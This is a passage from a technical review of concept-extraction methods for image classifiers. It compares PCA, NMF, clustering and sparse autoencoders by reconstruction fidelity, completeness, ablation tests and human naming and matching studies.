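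The worked example shows why this can help. PC2 means "either A or B", so images of A and images of B have the highest projections. Clustering them gives two clusters with means (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are the original concepts. In Inception-V3, one vector for the class "police van" responded to both vehicle parts and dogs' paws, and Graziani and colleagues split it into dog fur and the graphics of the police logo. But the ranking came before the split, so dog fur could have its rank only because it shared a vector with the logo. The researcher also chooses a distance threshold, which determines how finely the method splits a vector.

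### Non-negative factorisation

Zhang and colleagues apply NMF to V, the table of activation vectors described earlier. They look for scores S and directions P, both with no negative entries, that minimise ‖V − SP‖. For a new image, they keep P fixed and solve only for the scores.

On the worked example, NMF with two directions returns A and B exactly. An image of A has the activation vector (1, 0). If a direction used to rebuild it had any weight on the second neuron, it would add some B, which no other direction could subtract because NMF allows no negative values. One direction must therefore be (1, 0), and by the same reasoning the other must be (0, 1). PCA allows negative values, so it can rebuild A as a positive amount of PC1 plus some PC2.

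Non-negativity suits activations after a ReLU, which are already zero or positive. Each activation vector becomes a sum of parts, and a score of zero means a part is absent. Images from one end of a direction are therefore enough to interpret it, whereas a PC needs images from both ends. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, add that the constraint encourages zeros in both tables. Each direction then uses fewer neurons, and each image uses fewer directions.

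CRAFT applies NMF to image crops instead of single positions. To explain a class, it collects the images that the network assigns to that class, including misclassified ones, because the aim is to explain the network and not the labels. It takes random crops of these images, resizes them to full size, and averages each channel over positions before the factorisation. Resizing the crops avoids ACE's grey padding, which Fel and colleagues suspect introduces artefacts.

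If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that score highest for it and repeats the factorisation in an earlier layer. The reasoning is that a classifier's late layers merge everything that belongs to a class, so parts that have blended there may still be separate in the earlier one.

The constraint also has costs:

- Layers with negative values need a variant such as semi-NMF, which relaxes the constraint.
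- Two non-negative directions can never be more than 90 degrees apart. The earlier example of superposition, with three features at 120 degrees to one another, is therefore out of reach.
- A contrast such as "black birds to white birds" needs two directions instead of one.
- PCA rebuilds the activations at least as accurately with the same number of directions. NMF also has no separate term for the average activation, so its directions have to account for that too.

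NMF also may not have a unique solution. If B occurs only in images that also contain A, the possible activation vectors are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). NMF can then reconstruct them perfectly using A as one direction and B, "A and B equally", or anything in between as the other.

Researchers also choose how many directions to learn. The first ten PCs stay the same whether they keep ten or fifty. But as Zhang and colleagues note, NMF finds a new set whenever the number changes, so adding an eleventh direction can alter the other ten.

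### Directions that preserve the prediction

The reconstruction methods in the table above use no information about what the network does with its activations. Yeh and colleagues instead train concept vectors so that the rest of the network can still predict the right class from them. Their method needs class labels but no concept labels.

For each image region, the method computes the projections onto the concept vectors and sets values below a threshold to zero. A small trainable network maps the results back to the size of the original layer, and the remaining layers of the classifier, which stay fixed, produce class probabilities. Training adjusts the concept vectors and the small network to maximise

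log P(correct class) + λ₁ × (similarity to nearest patches) − λ₂ × (similarity between vectors).

The last two terms are the coherence regulariser. One rewards each vector for lying close to its *K* nearest image patches, which should make those patches resemble one another. The other penalises vectors that point the same way. Yeh and colleagues set *K* to half the average number of images per class. The researcher chooses λ₁ and λ₂ to balance predicting the class against keeping the vectors coherent and distinct.

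The penalty does not prevent all duplicates. Of 70 vectors trained in an Inception-V3 that classified 50 kinds of animal, 53 remained after one of any pair with a similarity above 0.95 was removed. One of these responded to grass and mattered for classifying squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. ACE works on one class at a time, so it would have had to find grass separately for each animal.

These vectors did better than PCs in the test with synthetic shapes described earlier. Clustering did no better than PCA. Participants identified an average of 3.75 of the five relevant shapes from k-means clusters and 3.0 from ACE, although only eight people tried each method.

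### Rotating the axes and pairing directions

In *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) keep the axes orthogonal, as in PCA, but choose them for sparsity instead of variance. They observe that one patch of an image rarely shows two mutually exclusive concepts, such as a car and the sky. They therefore look for a rotation of the axes, and a threshold for each axis, so that the values at each position exceed the threshold on as few axes as possible, ideally just one.

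In the worked example, the original neurons satisfy this requirement. With a threshold of 0.5 on each neuron, an image of A exceeds only the first threshold and an image of B only the second. On the PCs' axes, an image of A exceeds the same threshold on both. The requirement is harder to apply when concepts are not exclusive, because a patch of a red car is both "red" and "car". Like PCA, the method can't represent superposition.

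In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas dropped the requirement that concept directions be at right angles to each other and gave each concept two directions. One is used to read the concept from an activation vector, and the other describes how the concept changes the vector when it is present.

The best direction for reading a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activations, even in two dimensions. Suppose concept A adds (1, 0) to the activation vector, and background brightness adds some multiple of (1, 1). The projection onto (1, 0) then rises with brightness as well as with A. The dot product with (1, −1) cancels brightness and still gives 1 for A, so the best direction for reading A is 45 degrees away from (1, 0).

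The distinction affects how one should use a CAV, which is a reading direction because it comes from a classifier. A step along (1, −1) adds A but also removes brightness, since (1, −1) equals 2 × (1, 0) minus (1, 1). Either change could affect the class score.

The method estimates the writing direction as cov[x, z] / var[z], where x is the activation vector and z is its projection onto the reading direction. If z is a yes-or-no label, this formula is the difference of means. The formula assumes that everything else in the image varies independently of the concept. The worked example violates that assumption, so the formula gives the writing direction (1, −0.25) even though the reading direction (1, 0) reads A perfectly.

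Doumanoglou and colleagues find the reading directions by clustering, again allowing only a few to be active at each position. They also use the rest of the network, through a training term that matches cases where the concept detectors are inconclusive with cases where the network's prediction is uncertain. The method recovered the true pairs in synthetic data and often scored substantially better than PCA and NMF on automatic measures in real networks. However, the researcher has to balance many training terms, whereas PCA has none.

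### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also has separate directions for reading and writing, but it learns them by rebuilding the activations. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, train SAEs on vision transformers, networks that split an image into patches and produce an activation vector for each. The SAE computes

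f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The rows of W_enc detect the concepts, f holds their strengths, and the columns of W_dec are the directions used to reconstruct x. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² plus λ times the sum of the strengths, so a larger λ leaves fewer directions active. A common variant, the TopK SAE, instead keeps the *k* largest strengths and sets the others to zero. One of these SAEs has 24,576 directions, far more than the layer has neurons, which makes the method well suited to superposition.

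Stevens and colleagues found a direction in CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, that responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement at Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. The closest match in DINOv2, a model trained without captions, responded most strongly to lamps. These are selected examples, so they show that such directions exist but not how common they are.

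An SAE with spare directions can bring back the "cat plus car" problem. Suppose concepts A and B occur independently and the SAE's directions all have length one. An image with both concepts needs a strength of 1 for each, a total of 2. A separate direction for "A and B", (0.71, 0.71), rebuilds the same image with a strength of 1.41. The penalty therefore favours using a spare direction for this mixture, which PCA might also return.

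Fel and colleagues tested SAEs on synthetic collages of four objects, using as many directions as there were kinds of object. For each object, they picked the direction and threshold that best detected it. In ResNet50, the average accuracy was 83% for PCA, 84% for ICA and about 82% for TopK SAEs. These scores are only slightly better than the 80% accuracy from always predicting "absent" if there are 20 kinds of object that appear equally often. Their proposed variant, the archetypal SAE, reached 96%. It requires every direction to be a weighted average of points from the data, which in practice are k-means centres.

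### Different training runs

PCA gives the same PCs every time on the same activations, apart from their signs and any ties in variance. K-means, NMF and SAEs usually start from random values, so they can reach different solutions on different runs.

To measure this, Fel and colleagues trained each method four times on DINOv2 with different random starts, matched the directions from each pair of runs one to one, and averaged the cosines. TopK SAEs scored 0.54 and two variants of NMF scored about 0.93. They interpret a score near 0.5 to mean that roughly half the concepts recur in another run and half are new. Every direction moving by about 60 degrees could also produce that score, and would be worse for anyone trying to name the concepts.

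The NMF variants were more stable but rebuilt the activations less accurately, accounting for 55% to 67% of the variance, compared with 90% for the TopK SAE. Their lists also contained nearly identical directions, which may make it easier to match directions between runs.

The archetypal SAE seemed to avoid this trade-off, with a stability of 0.93 while explaining about 89% of the variance. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) showed that the stability came from the starting point, because every archetypal run began from the same k-means centres and so had identical directions before training. They compared pairs of runs on DINOv2 using one minus the average cosine, so a lower score means the runs are more alike. Archetypal SAEs scored 0.243, compared with 0.433 for ordinary SAEs with random starts and 0.068 for ordinary SAEs that started from the k-means centres. With the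 same start, the archetypal constraint therefore made runs less alike.

In a small language model, archetypal SAEs given different starting points converged more slowly than ordinary ones. The vision test used only photographs of rabbits and one set of training settings, but it is still strong evidence against the original explanation. Starting every run from the same point makes results repeatable, but it can't show that independent runs would find the same concepts. PCA's repeatability has the same limit, since PCA returns the same "A rather than B" direction every time.

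Other changes to training may help. *Aligned Training* (2026), by the same two researchers, ties each reading direction to its writing direction, which removes some of the freedom that lets runs produce different results. This made both ReLU and TopK SAEs more stable.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that SAEs trained on language models learn a large set of directions that recur across runs and a smaller set that do not, and that longer training does not remove the unstable ones. In SAEs trained on a language model with random weights, the share of stable directions was much smaller, but automatically written explanations of the directions could still score highly.

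## Checking how much of the network's behaviour the directions keep

Before recruiting any participants, a researcher with several sets of directions for the same layer can measure how well each set preserves the network's output. This requires only the network, the directions and some images that were not used to fit them.

### Rebuilding the activations

Fidelity measures how closely the network's output matches the original when the activations are rebuilt from *k* directions alone. PCA rebuilds each activation vector by adding its *k* projections to the average vector, NMF adds up *k* non-negative parts, and k-means replaces the vector with the nearest cluster centre.

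Zhang and colleagues make the comparison in two ways. Classification fidelity is the share of images whose predicted label stays the same. Relative error is the total change in a class score divided by the total score, Σ|F − F̂| / Σ|F|, where F is an image's original score and F̂ is its score after rebuilding. Suppose three images of a class have scores of 10, 8 and 6, and rebuilding changes them to 9, 8 and 3. The relative error is 4/24, or 17%. If only the third image's predicted label changes, classification fidelity is 67%.

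Zhang and colleagues ran this check on the last block of two ResNet50s, one trained on ImageNet and one fine-tuned on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. They fitted separate directions for every class, using 5 to 50 directions in steps of five. PCA had the best fidelity on both measures. NMF came close but fell further behind as the number of directions grew, and clustering was worst. With 30 or more directions, classifying from the rebuilt activations lowered accuracy by 2 to 5% for PCA and NMF.

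PCA's lower relative error may be partly due to the average vector, which NMF does not use. The class scores are linear in this layer's activations, so the average activation vector of a class gives its average score. In the example above, a reconstruction from the average vector alone, with no directions, gives a score of 8 for every image, and the relative error is again 17%.

PCA has slightly higher fidelity, but people in the same study found its directions harder to interpret.

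### Three methods side by side

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) compared the same three methods on the activations themselves, without running the rest of the network. It used the last layer of three networks and averaged the results over ten ImageNet classes. The table gives the figures for ResNet50. Lower is better in every row except the share of zero weights.

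| Measure | PCA | NMF | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error of the rebuilt activations | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Share of weights that are zero | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| Change in directions between samples of images | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Distance between the original and rebuilt distributions | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Distance of rebuilt vectors from real ones | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

PCA's advantage over NMF in reconstruction error was just as small in the other two networks, at 0.03 in EfficientNetV2 and 0.02 in MobileNetV2. In ResNet50, PCA's rebuilt vectors were less realistic, perhaps because PCA can produce negative activations in a layer where a ReLU has removed them all. K-means can't produce negative activations there because each of its rebuilt vectors is an average of real ones, but it reduces all the variety in a class to a few points.

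PCA's directions also changed the most when Fel and colleagues refitted each method on different subsets of 1,000 images. The near-ties between eigenvalues discussed earlier may be the reason. A PC that only changed sign would also count as unstable unless the matching ignored signs. Fel and colleagues concluded that NMF strikes the best balance and used it for the rest of their work, although PCA did slightly better on fidelity alone.

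### Why variance is not importance

Explained variance, the share of a layer's total variance that lies along the chosen directions, takes even less computation than fidelity because it doesn't involve the rest of the network. In AlexNet's fc1 layer, which has 4,096 neurons, 42 PCs explain 80% of the variance. Dey and colleagues found that reaching the same share with neurons takes the 2,782 with the highest variance.

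PCA is guaranteed to do at least as well in this comparison, because it maximises explained variance. The size of the gap is still useful, because it shows that the neurons in this layer vary together a great deal. The number of PCs needed also depends heavily on the variance threshold. *NISP* (2017), a study of how to remove neurons from networks, reports that explaining 95% of the variance in AlexNet's next layer takes 2,234 PCs. A few dozen PCs may therefore be enough to summarise a layer at an 80% threshold but far too few at 95%.

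High variance also doesn't guarantee an effect on the output. Suppose a layer has two neurons that vary independently. The first tracks brightness and has a variance of 9, and the second tracks stripes and has a variance of 1. The score for "zebra" is three times the second neuron's activation. PC1 is brightness and explains 90% of the variance, but an explanation that kept only PC1 would give every image the same zebra score. Keeping only PC2, which explains the other 10%, would preserve the score exactly.

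If the class score is linear with weights **w**, leaving out a PC **v** with variance λ adds an error with variance λ(**v**·**w**)² to the score. The error therefore depends on both the PC's variance and its alignment with the weights. In an example from Fel and colleagues, grass in photographs of St Bernards may account for much of the activation vector but contribute little to the network's classification of the dog as a St Bernard.

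The same reasoning applies to NMF, which also minimises reconstruction error. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) point out that a small error in the activations can have a large effect on the prediction. An error of length 0.1 can shift the gap between two class scores by up to 0.1 times the length of the difference between their weight vectors. If the gap was narrow, this shift may change the label.

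One test used images that a ResNet34 classified correctly and rebuilt their activations with CRAFT, the NMF method that works on image crops. From the rebuilt activations, the network classified only 40% of the images in the class "train" correctly. This was a notably bad case, but it shows that a method can return plausible concepts while losing most of the predictions they are supposed to explain.

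Their own method, FACE, adds a penalty to NMF for changing the predictions. It minimises

½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ KL(p‖q),

where A holds the activations, UWᵀ is their reconstruction, and p and q are the class probabilities before and after rebuilding. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. It also limits how far they can differ, since the absolute differences between them add up to at most √(2 KL). A divergence of 0.02, for instance, guarantees a total difference of no more than 0.2.

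FACE kept 100% accuracy on every class in the same test. This result is less impressive than it looks because Bhusal and colleagues trained FACE to preserve the network's predictions, which CRAFT never uses.

### The completeness score

Directions can also contain enough information to predict the class even when a simple reconstruction fails to bring it out. Yeh and colleagues measure this with a completeness score:

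(accuracy using the concepts − chance accuracy) / (network's accuracy − chance accuracy).

The accuracy using the concepts is the highest that any map from the projections back to the layer can achieve, with the rest of the network unchanged. In practice, the map is the small trainable network that is also used to learn the concept vectors. If a classifier of 50 animals is right 90% of the time, chance is 2%, and the accuracy using the concepts is 75%, the completeness score is (75 − 2)/(90 − 2), or 0.83.

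Completeness is a property of the whole set of concepts. For example, a network might output 1 when an image contains an odd number of *m* patterns, each present in half of all images independently of the others. Knowing which of *m* − 1 patterns are present predicts the output no better than chance, so *m* − 1 concepts have a completeness of 0 and all *m* have a completeness of 1. A method that scores concepts one at a time could therefore miss all of them.

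Yeh and colleagues divide the credit among concepts using ConceptSHAP, which averages how much each concept adds to the score across all combinations of the other concepts. With two patterns, each would receive 0.5.

They also proved that PCs can be the best possible concepts by this standard. The first *m* PCs maximise a version of completeness that uses squared error in place of accuracy, provided that:

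- The rest of the network is an isometry, meaning that it preserves distances: two activation vectors that are a certain distance apart give outputs exactly as far apart.
- The network's output is already perfect, with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class.
- Each image has a single activation vector, the concept scores are plain projections without a threshold, and the map back to the layer is linear.

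The first *m* PCs reconstruct the activations with the least squared error, and an isometry preserves that error at the output. Since the original outputs equal the labels, the PCs also give the predictions closest to the labels.

Yeh and colleagues call the assumptions extremely stringent. The isometry assumption can fail badly in ResNet50. The network's final step turns 2,048 averages into 1,000 class scores, so activations can change along at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting any score. PCA may use components for those directions if they have high variance. For earlier layers, the computation that follows is nonlinear and can greatly amplify small differences.

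Yeh and colleagues trained concept vectors for completeness, and these had higher completeness scores than PCs, k-means clusters and ACE, both on their synthetic shapes and on photographs of 50 kinds of animal. This is to be expected, since none of the other methods optimises the score. When they removed the completeness term from their training, the score dropped sharply.

### Removing directions

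One can instead remove directions, which is called ablation, and measure how much the network's performance drops. Dey and colleagues removed the highest-variance PCs from each layer of AlexNet, one after another, and compared the loss of accuracy with that from removing the highest-variance neurons. In most layers, removing the PCs reduced accuracy more.

This supports their view that PCs affect what the network does, but the comparison isn't entirely even. Removing 42 PCs from fc1 takes away 80% of its variance, while removing 42 neurons takes away far less. Removing the PCs could do more damage only because it removes more of the activation vector. Removing equal amounts of variance would better test whether PCs have a large effect relative to the variance they carry.

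Graziani and colleagues removed concepts found by their method of ranking and splitting singular vectors, first by covering the relevant pixels in the images. Covering one concept cut accuracy by at least 80% for nearly 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and covering five did so for 962 classes. But an image with parts blanked out is unlike anything in the training data, so some of the drop may be unrelated to the concept.

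They therefore repeated the test inside Inception-V3 by zeroing the weights most strongly linked to each concept. For the top concept of the class "lionfish", this meant 204 of 2,048 weights. Removing the top five concepts lowered test accuracy from 0.762 to 0.676, about three times the drop from zeroing random weights, which lowered it to 0.734.

That is decent evidence that the method finds something the network uses. However, the neurons with large weights in a concept vector may also be unusually active. If so, removing them would do more harm than removing random neurons, whatever they represented. A better control would remove random neurons with similar activity.

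Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, object to deletion tests altogether, partly because setting a concept to zero may not remove it. This is a particular problem for PCs. In the earlier worked example, where PC2 means "either A or B", images with neither concept have a projection of −0.28, so setting it to zero would make them more like images that contain A or B. With NMF, zero means that the part is absent, so the same deletion test measures different things for the two methods.

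They also object that deletion can create activation vectors that no real image would produce, and that a nonlinear network may respond to these unpredictably. This risk is smaller in ResNet50's last block, where the remaining computation is linear.

However, linearity makes some deletion tests uninformative. Fel and colleagues removed concepts in order of importance and plotted the fall in the class score, or started with none and added them back. They proved that in the last layer, several standard ways of ranking concepts all give the best possible curves, so a good curve there confirms the ranking but is little evidence about the directions.

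*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a similar pair of measures for SAEs, based on the class score from a newly trained linear classifier. Sufficiency is the fraction of the score lost when only the top *k* directions are kept, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the fraction lost when those *k* directions are removed, so higher is better. Because the classifier is linear, the two fractions add up to one when the score is positive, apart from constant terms and reconstruction error, so either one nearly determines the other.

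### Testing the measures themselves

The true fidelity of an explanation is generally unknown, so it is hard to tell whether a measure of fidelity works. To address this, Kumar and Ahuja built explanations of known quality for a ResNet50 fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs. The perfect explanation used the final layer's weights, splitting each class's weight vector into a direction and an importance score (its length). They then randomised the importance scores, and then the directions too. A sound measure should give a worse score at each step.

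The table shows the share of predictions that matched the network's under each measure. It also shows the error in the class probabilities under SURF, the measure Kumar and Ahuja propose.

| Explanation | Rebuilding, as in ICE | Completeness | SURF | SURF probability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 9.0% | 100% | 0.00 |
| Random importance scores | 100% | 9.0% | 97.5% | 0.86 |
| Random directions too | 3.3% | 97.6% | 1.3% | 0.88 |

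The rebuilding check of Zhang and colleagues, who introduced ICE, detected random directions but not random importance scores, because it doesn't use the scores. This limitation matters for anyone who shows people a ranked list of concepts, but it matters less for choosing between PCA and NMF as sets of directions.

The completeness results are more worrying. The perfect explanation contained everything needed to reproduce the predictions, so its low score must come from the trained map failing to find a good solution. The random directions scored 97.6%, which means the trained map can account for much of the score, so a high completeness score can't show that the directions are meaningful.

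SURF predicts each class score using only an image's concept values and their importance scores, multiplying each value by its importance and adding the results. Kumar and Ahuja argue that this is roughly the calculation a person would have to do to get from the explanation to the prediction. They measure the error across all the classes because an explanation can get the top label right and the other scores wrong.

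With five concepts per class, no existing method did well on the Caltech-101 network. The probability error, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.20 for an SAE, 0.63 for the NMF method of Zhang and colleagues, 0.88 for CRAFT and 0.93 for the singular-vector method of Graziani and colleagues. On a vision transformer that estimates people's ages, the singular-vector method was off by 32.6 years on average and the SAE by 3.7. The benchmark did not include plain PCA.

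SURF is a demanding standard. The NMF method had a large probability error but still matched the network's top label 98.9% of the time, which may be enough for someone who only wants to explain the label. SURF also applies the directions to images of every class, although most of the methods fit them to images of one class. It works only in the final layer, where the true calculation is linear.

With more concepts, the NMF method, CRAFT, the singular-vector method and the method of Yeh and colleagues improved only slightly or got worse on at least one of SURF's two error measures. The two methods that improved steadily represent each concept by several directions instead of one. Their gains levelled off, and Kumar and Ahuja suggest using this levelling-off to choose the number of concepts.

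## Asking people to name and match directions

Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran the most direct human comparison of PCs with learned concept vectors. NMF did far better than PCA when they showed people the directions, although PCA preserved the output slightly better when they rebuilt the network's activations. Fel and colleagues cited the experiment in 2023 when they recommended NMF as a middle ground between PCA and k-means, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) cites it for the same point.

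### Matching a region to a direction

Zhang and colleagues divided 157 paid participants into nine groups of about 17. Each group saw directions from one method (NMF, clustering or PCA) in one of three networks: a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, an Inception-V3 trained on ImageNet, or a ResNet50 fine-tuned on the CUB bird photographs.

Participants learned what a direction responds to from five prototype images, with the strongest regions highlighted. They then saw a test image with a highlighted region and picked which of five candidate directions it belonged to. Each person did this for 15 test images, so someone guessing would get three right on average, or 20%.

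| Network and images | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

All three PCA groups did better than chance, so the PCs had some meaning to them. But in the ImageNet ResNet50, people got about 11 of the 15 images right with NMF directions and fewer than 6 with PCs.

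Lucky guesses make the gap between PCA and NMF look smaller than it is. If people know some of the answers and guess the rest at random, the 37.8% score for PCA means they knew only 22% of the answers, and the 74.4% score for NMF means they knew 68%. The same correction gives 25% for PCA and 53% for NMF in Inception-V3, and 46% and 76% with the bird images.

The evidence that clustering beats PCA is weaker. The paper's text reports that it does, but the results table for Inception-V3 gives p = 0.754 for this comparison, which means that a gap at least this large would occur about three-quarters of the time even if the two methods were equally good. With 17 people answering 15 questions each, the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 4 points from chance variation in the answers alone, and differences in ability between people add to that. Clustering's lead of 4.8 points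 could easily be due to chance, while NMF's lead of 22.6 points over PCA is far too large to explain that way.

Zhang and colleagues also excluded participants who scored below chance. This rule removes only some of the people who weren't paying attention. Someone who guessed on all 15 images would still get at least three right 60% of the time, and the guessers who passed would average 27% correct. The rule also removes people who tried hard but couldn't make sense of the directions. The PCA groups, whose scores were closest to chance, probably had more of these people, so the exclusions may well have made PCs look better than they are.

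People can also find the right answer by elimination. If four candidates clearly show ears, grass, water and wheels, a region that fits none of them must belong to the fifth, even if the fifth shows nothing recognizable.

Colin and colleagues measured a similar shortcut in a task with two choices. They replaced the images meant to explain a neuron with images that gave almost no information about it, but kept the images showing what the neuron does not respond to. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, compared with 50% by chance. The matching task had no such contrasting images, so these figures don't apply to it, but people may also be able to match correctly there without understanding the direction.

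### Why PCs are easy to confuse

Matching depends on how distinct the five candidates are, as well as whether each makes sense. In the earlier example of two concepts that never occur together, PC1 means "A rather than B" and PC2 means "either A or B". The prototypes for PC1 would all show A, while some of those for PC2 would show A and others B. If a test region from PC2 showed A, a sensible participant would choose PC1 and be marked wrong.

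Suppose these two PCs were the only candidates, with equal numbers of test regions from each. Someone who recognised A and B perfectly would get every PC1 region right but only half of the PC2 regions, for a score of 75%. The same person would score 100% with the NMF directions, which are A and B themselves.

PCs tend to overlap in this way because of the geometry of the layer. After a ReLU, every activation vector lies in the corner of the space where all coordinates are zero or positive. Two directions in that corner can be at right angles only if they have no neurons in common. PCs are always at right angles and usually give some weight to most neurons, so at most one of them can lie in the corner, and the others have both positive and negative weights.

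No activation vector can line up closely with a direction that points well outside the corner. If the direction's positive and negative weights are equally strong, the smallest possible angle is 45 degrees, the angle between an image of A and PC1. A region can therefore score highly on a PC and still contain much else, including patterns that other PCs respond to.

NMF directions have no negative weights, so the activations of an image region showing a single part can lie almost exactly along one of them. Cluster centres have no negative values either, but a centre may average regions that have little in common. Fel and colleagues describe NMF as representing an image by its parts and PCA as representing it holistically.

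This explanation applies only to layers without negative activations. PCs might be less disadvantaged in a vision transformer, whose activations can be positive or negative.

### Seeing only one end of a PC

Zhang and colleagues showed only the positive end of each PC, which leaves out half of what the PC represents. Because the sign is arbitrary, the name people give a PC also depends on which sign the software returns. In the example, people would name PC1 after A, or after B if the sign were flipped, and neither name would describe the contrast between the two.

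It is hard to tell whether showing both ends would have raised the scores. If one end of a PC shows black birds and the other shows white ones, seeing both makes it obvious that the PC is about colour, while the black birds alone might suggest crows or feathers. But if the two ends show dogs and car wheels, the second set gives people more to remember and makes a two-word name harder to find.

The matching scores for PCs therefore measure how well people understand one half of each axis, whereas Dey and colleagues showed the whole axis.

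### Agreeing on a name

After the matching task, participants named each direction in one or two words. Zhang and colleagues scored agreement between participants by comparing the names' word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. A higher score means the names were closer in meaning.

| Network and images | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
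| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| ResNet50, birds | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.59 |

PCA came last again, but the gaps were small and only the results for birds were statistically significant. These results are much weaker evidence against PCs than the matching scores are.

Word embeddings are also an imprecise measure of agreement. They tend to give similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, so "cat" and "dog" can score highly even though they are competing interpretations of a direction. Unrelated words rarely score zero, so a score of 0.52 is hard to judge without knowing how the names people give to unrelated directions would score.

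The scores also depend on the images. PCs for the bird network scored 0.59, the same as NMF directions for the ImageNet ResNet50. People describing birds probably use a small set of words, such as "wings", "beaks" and "feathers", which would raise the score for every method. Scores are therefore best compared within the same row.

Participants also could not answer that they saw no concept, so anyone who saw none would have to write something else, and the main object in the photographs is an obvious choice. Zhang and colleagues fitted their directions to one class at a time, so several people who saw no concept might all write "dog" and appear to agree.

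Some later studies allow for directions without a clear meaning. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) sorts SAE directions into categories such as colour, background and position, with a separate category for uninterpretable ones. To reduce the effect of their own bias, the researchers had 16 students with no specialist knowledge of the field judge how interpretable SAE directions and neurons were.

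In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), people judged a selection of NMF directions from 162 networks. They saw the 64 images that scored highest on each direction, with at most one image per kind of object, and labeled the direction semantic, visual, both or neither. Individual raters matched the majority label only 65% of the time. When the researchers randomly split the raters in half, the two halves had the same majority label in 57% of splits.

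These results show that people can disagree considerably even about NMF directions, and on a question that seems easier than naming them. But some of the disagreement is probably because some directions mix semantic and visual content. Where the majority label was "both", the raters who disagreed split almost evenly between "semantic" (44%) and "visual" (42%).

Excluding poor answers can hide the same problem. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) asked 21 participants to name two SAE directions from five images each, then excluded those whose names for both directions were missing or very unspecific. This is a reasonable check on effort, but a careful participant would also be expected to give a vague name to a direction without a clear meaning. The study included only two directions because naming them took participants 25 minutes on average, so naming every direction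 in a layer this way would take a great deal of time.

In both ImageNet conditions, Zhang and colleagues' participants were as confident about PCs as about NMF directions, although they matched the PCs far less accurately. If a researcher looks at the top images for a PC and feels certain of its label, that certainty is therefore weak evidence that the label is right.

### Shapes with a known answer

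Yeh and colleagues knew the right answers in advance in their user study, so they didn't have to judge free-form names. They tested PCA, k-means, their own method and two versions of ACE on their synthetic images.

Yeh and colleagues recruited 20 graduate students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each student saw directions from two randomly chosen methods, so each method had eight participants. For each direction, the students picked the shape that its ten closest patches had in common. Like Zhang and colleagues, Yeh and colleagues showed only one end of each PC.

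The main score is the number of distinct relevant shapes a person found with five directions. Across eight people, the total was 31 for PCs and 30 for k-means clusters, so the difference comes down to one answer.

They also counted how often people gave the most common answer for a direction. By this measure, PCA was the worst of the five methods:

| Method | Relevant shapes found, of 5 | Answers matching the most common one, of 40 |
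|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 5.0 | 40 |
| k-means | 3.75 | 38 |
| ACE, using patches | 3.0 | 37 |
| ACE, using segments | 2.75 | 38 |
| PCA | 3.875 | 35 |

Only five of the 40 answers for PCA differed from the most common answer for the same PC. One PC showed two shapes in all ten patches. If the eight students split evenly over which shape to pick, that PC would account for four of those five answers.

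People mostly agreed on what ACE's clusters showed, but several clusters showed the same shape, so people found fewer relevant shapes. PCs are less likely to repeat a shape outright because they are orthogonal. This may be why they covered the shapes slightly better than clusters did, even though people agreed least about what each PC showed.

The students chose from a list of simple shapes, so the study provides little evidence about whether people could name PCs computed from photographs. The study is also limited because it used only five PCs. Seven of the eight students found four shapes from the PCs and one found three, so asking more students about the same PCs would hardly change the result, but using a new set of PCs might.

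Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, criticise Yeh and colleagues for not comparing their method with similar ones in a rigorous human study. The criticism seems a little harsh, since Yeh and colleagues' study did compare the method with ACE, k-means and PCA, but it's fair for photographs.

Their own method shows one way to use PCs without naming them. It first groups similar image segments, then applies PCA within each group and keeps the top few components. These components define a subspace, such as a plane, and the method treats the whole subspace as one concept. It explains the concept by displaying the segments with the largest projections onto the subspace.

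This avoids several problems with individual PCs. The length of a projection onto a plane doesn't change if the axes flip sign or rotate within the plane, as they can when two eigenvalues are nearly equal. People also name the group of segments rather than the PCs, which only describe how the group's members vary. The clustering still has to produce a group that makes sense.

### Pointing to and describing directions in newer networks

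The largest recent study of this kind, by Colin and colleagues in 2026, covers six vision transformers. They collected more than 15,000 responses and analysed about 13,400, from the 377 participants who passed their quality checks. All the directions came from sparse autoencoders.

The study used one image from each of 559 broad classes and selected the three SAE directions that contributed most to the network's prediction for each image. For each direction, participants saw an artificial image generated to excite it, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heatmaps of where it was active in each photograph.

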